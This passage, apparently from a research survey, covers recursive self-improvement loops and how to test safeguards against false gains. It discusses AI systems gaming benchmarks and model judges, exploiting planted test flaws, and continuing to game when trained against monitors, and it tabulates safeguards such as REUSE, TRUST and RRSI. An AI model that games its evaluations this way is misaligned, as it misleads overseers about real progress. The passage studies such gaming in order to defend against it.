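| After changes under RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unrestricted loop gained 3.4 points on its own tasks, 2.0 on new tasks of the same kind and only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. An audit limited to the legal benchmark would therefore have missed most of the problem. It would also have found little difference between the two loops.

Regularized recursive self-improvement (RRSI) restricts how the loop proposes changes and how it chooses among them. It limits how many edits a proposal can combine and tightens that limit as the run goes on. A model rejects edits that contain answers or benchmark-specific details before the loop scores them. The loop also rejects changes that add too much running cost for the gain, and it tries to remove components that have stopped helping. The average score on other benchmarks was 41.9 without the restrictions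 on proposals and 41.0 without those on choices.

Model judges graded some of these tasks, so a harness might have gained points by exploiting the judges' biases. A separate engineering experiment makes this less likely as a general explanation, because simulations graded the designs and RRSI still gained 4.3 points on a benchmark the loop had not used.

A search can also go on too long. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in RSIBench-Data, a benchmark that tests agents on research into training data, 78.26 percent of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower one. Luck in the best score may explain part of the decline. Researchers working on another system, Athanor, retested 23 candidates that had scored best, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

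### Which evidence supports which claim?

A gain that carries over to new tasks still does not show that the loop will produce one again or that its improver got better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore set a separate standard for each claim:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | The first and final systems compared on tasks unused for any choice, with a grader that does not share the development judge's errors | A higher development score, or many accepted changes |
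| Gains accumulate | Audits of the versions kept at several points in the run | One audit at the end |
| The loop's gains are repeatable | Audits of two or more complete runs from the same start | Several tests of one finished system |
| The improver is better | A swap test with equal budgets | A better final system, or a comparison with a frozen improver |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows, with the total cost | Development scores that rise faster and faster |

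A study needs evidence only for the claims it makes. A loop with a fixed improver can produce better systems, accumulate gains and do so repeatably, which may be all its users need. A later claim can also hold when an earlier one fails. For example, a loop might reliably end with a better system even though some rounds make the system worse.

Two complete runs are a minimum and do not establish reliability. A loop that succeeds in 22 percent of runs will succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. A loop that succeeds in 55 percent of runs has about the same chance of succeeding five times in a row. Researchers should therefore state how often they expect the loop to succeed and choose the number of runs to match.

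If a model judge supplies the audit scores, researchers also need to check the judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend measuring its agreement with a trusted reference on outputs produced after training or selection. A check made beforehand can go out of date, as Zhou's experiments showed.

### How to test a safeguard

A safeguard works if it causes the loop to keep fewer false gains. To test this, researchers need to run the loop with and without the safeguard. Pu, Gao and colleagues propose a similar method for comparing improvers, called paired continuation, in which researchers copy a system and continue both copies with matched budgets. To apply it here, researchers would give only one copy the safeguard.

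The loops with and without safeguards should have the same total budget, not only the same number of rounds. If a safeguard tests every candidate ten times, the unprotected loop could spend the same money on more proposals. That total should include the cost of rejected candidates, calls to judges and any repairs that people make.

A third copy should reject changes at random, at the same rate as the safeguard. Any rule that rejects many changes will reduce the number of false promotions, even if it cannot tell good changes from bad ones. In this hypothetical example, each loop considers 50 real improvements and 150 worthless changes:

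| Loop | Real improvements kept | Worthless changes kept | Share of kept changes that are worthless | Real improvements refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48 | 32 | 40% | 2 |
| Random refusal | 24 | 16 | 40% | 26 |
| Safeguard | 38 | 2 | 5% | 12 |

Random refusal halves the number of false promotions, but they still make up 40 percent of the changes kept. The safeguard keeps the same number of changes as random refusal, but far fewer of them are false promotions. It also refuses 12 real improvements, which a count of false promotions does not show. To measure this loss, researchers have to test refused changes too, or at least a random sample of them.

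#### Planting cheats and real improvements

Researchers can test a safeguard on changes whose value they already know. They might leave a flaw in a test so that an empty program passes, or disable a useful tool so that repairing it is a real improvement. The safeguard should refuse a change that exploits the flaw and accept one that repairs the tool.

Another team should plant some of the cheats without telling the people who designed the safeguard. Otherwise, the test shows only that the safeguard catches cheats they expected. The cheats should also look like ordinary bugs, so that the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

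Some runs should continue after researchers remove the flaw, because a safeguard that blocks new cheats may do nothing about one the system has already inherited, like the insecure instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

#### A reference that the loop never touches

To judge changes that nobody planted, researchers need a reference set of tasks that neither the self-improvement loop nor the safeguard can use. The safeguard's designers should not see the results on these tasks until they have fixed all the settings. The set should include new tasks of the same kind and tasks from other benchmarks, because a gain may carry over to similar tasks but not to other benchmarks.

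The reference also has to be large enough to measure the effect of a single change. Suppose two versions give different results on 10 percent of tasks. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points, so researchers could not reliably tell a one-point gain from no gain. With 50,000 examples, the number Sun and colleagues used to test REUSE, the standard error is about 0.14 points. Few agent benchmarks come close to that size, so planted changes are especially useful for testing agents.

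#### More rounds, stronger models and repeated runs

A safeguard may delay gaming without preventing it. Gaming on KernelBench became more common in longer runs, and some models rewarded for majority answers collapsed only after hundreds of steps. Researchers should therefore run the loop well past the point where the unprotected copy starts gaming.

Developers should also repeat the test with stronger models while leaving the safeguard unchanged, because they will often have to rely on it with a model more capable than any used to test it. If the rate of false promotions rises with each stronger model, success with the weaker ones is poor evidence that the safeguard will work with the next.

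A safeguard that works in every run of a small test may still fail in later runs. If it prevents all false promotions in 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent per run, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to below 5 percent would take 59 runs without a failure.

These tests would take considerable computing time, but not a prohibitive amount for an AI company. One search by the Mendel Gödel Machine on Polyglot took about 40 hours on eight high-end graphics chips. At that rate, running an unprotected loop, a protected loop and a loop with random refusals 30 times each would take about 150 days on one eight-chip machine, or 15 days on ten. Longer runs and stronger models would need more time, so researchers might start with small loops and repeat only the most informative comparisons at full scale.

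### What would count against a safeguard?

Researchers should decide before the test which results would count as failure. These results would weigh against a safeguard:

- The protected loop keeps as large a share of false gains as the loop with random refusals.
- The safeguard stops the cheats its designers knew about but misses those that another team planted.
- False promotions become more common as the number of rounds or the strength of the model increases.
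- The safeguard raises no alarms while the reference shows continued gaming, as happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a model directly against their monitors.
- The protected loop ends with a worse system than an unprotected loop that had the same budget.

A safeguard that slows progress may still be worth using if a false gain could cause serious harm, but the developer should know how much it slows progress. If the self-improvement loop never exploits the planted flaws when it runs without the safeguard, the test doesn't show whether the safeguard works, because there was nothing for it to prevent.

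### Safeguards and their missing tests

Most parts of this design appear in existing studies, but usually not in the same one. Sun and colleagues repeated their runs 30 times and used a separate reference, but they did not plant cheats. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used tests with known flaws but followed only one update. Xia and colleagues ran their loop with and without its restrictions, but the census lists no audited repeat of the whole run.

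| Safeguard | Tested on | Result | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's judge that answers first | School mathematics problems | Accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for a judge told to recompute | Many rounds on problems near the limit of the judge's ability |
| Wu and Raghunathan's trained judge | Hard science questions | 42.4% accuracy, compared with 11.4% with an untrained judge | Training that rewards a model for the judge's approval |
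| The slow teacher in *Co-rewarding* | Mathematics without known answers | 14.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.2% for a majority vote | Longer runs and stronger models |
| Agents that review their own work | KernelBench and ALE-Bench | Less gaming in some settings, more in others | Reviews that determine which version the loop keeps |
| Hidden scores in AIDE² | Rewriting a research agent | Gaming fell from 55% to 32% of kernel cases | A matching loop that selects on public scores |
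| Agents that attack and repair tests | Agent benchmarks | Exploits became much less successful | The same self-improvement loop with the original and repaired tests |
| Guo and colleagues' outside audit | Programs that play Atari games | 15.4 points, compared with 7.7 without protection | Longer runs on more varied tasks |
| The Red Queen system's changing evaluators | Coding and mathematical proofs | 82.1% on coding tasks, compared with 75.0%; no clear gain on proofs | Human grading of the new proofs, with equal budgets |
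| Sun and colleagues' REUSE | A program that predicts forest cover | 0 of 97 promotions were false, compared with 75 of 390 under a simple rule | Coding agents, model training and graders with planted flaws |
| Gao and colleagues' TRUST | Question answering and programming | 2.8% of accepted changes brought no gain, compared with 45.6% | Longer runs, with a correction for reused data set in advance |
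| Xia and colleagues' RRSI | Harnesses for legal work, coding and engineering | 43.6 on other professional benchmarks, compared with 40.3 | Repeated runs and loops that change a model's weights |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu's internal monitor | One coding model and three known exploits | Caught all 278 gamed responses, with 14 false alarms | Unexpected exploits over many updates |
| Inoculation prompting | Coding tasks that allow cheating | Other misconduct fell by 75–90%, but gaming continued | Several generations of models, each trained on the last one's output |
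| SAHOO's limits on drift | Coding, mathematics and truthfulness | Quality rose and average drift stayed below the limit | The same loop without the limits |
| A waiting period before building a successor | Still a proposal | None yet | Whether testers can find planted faults before the period ends |
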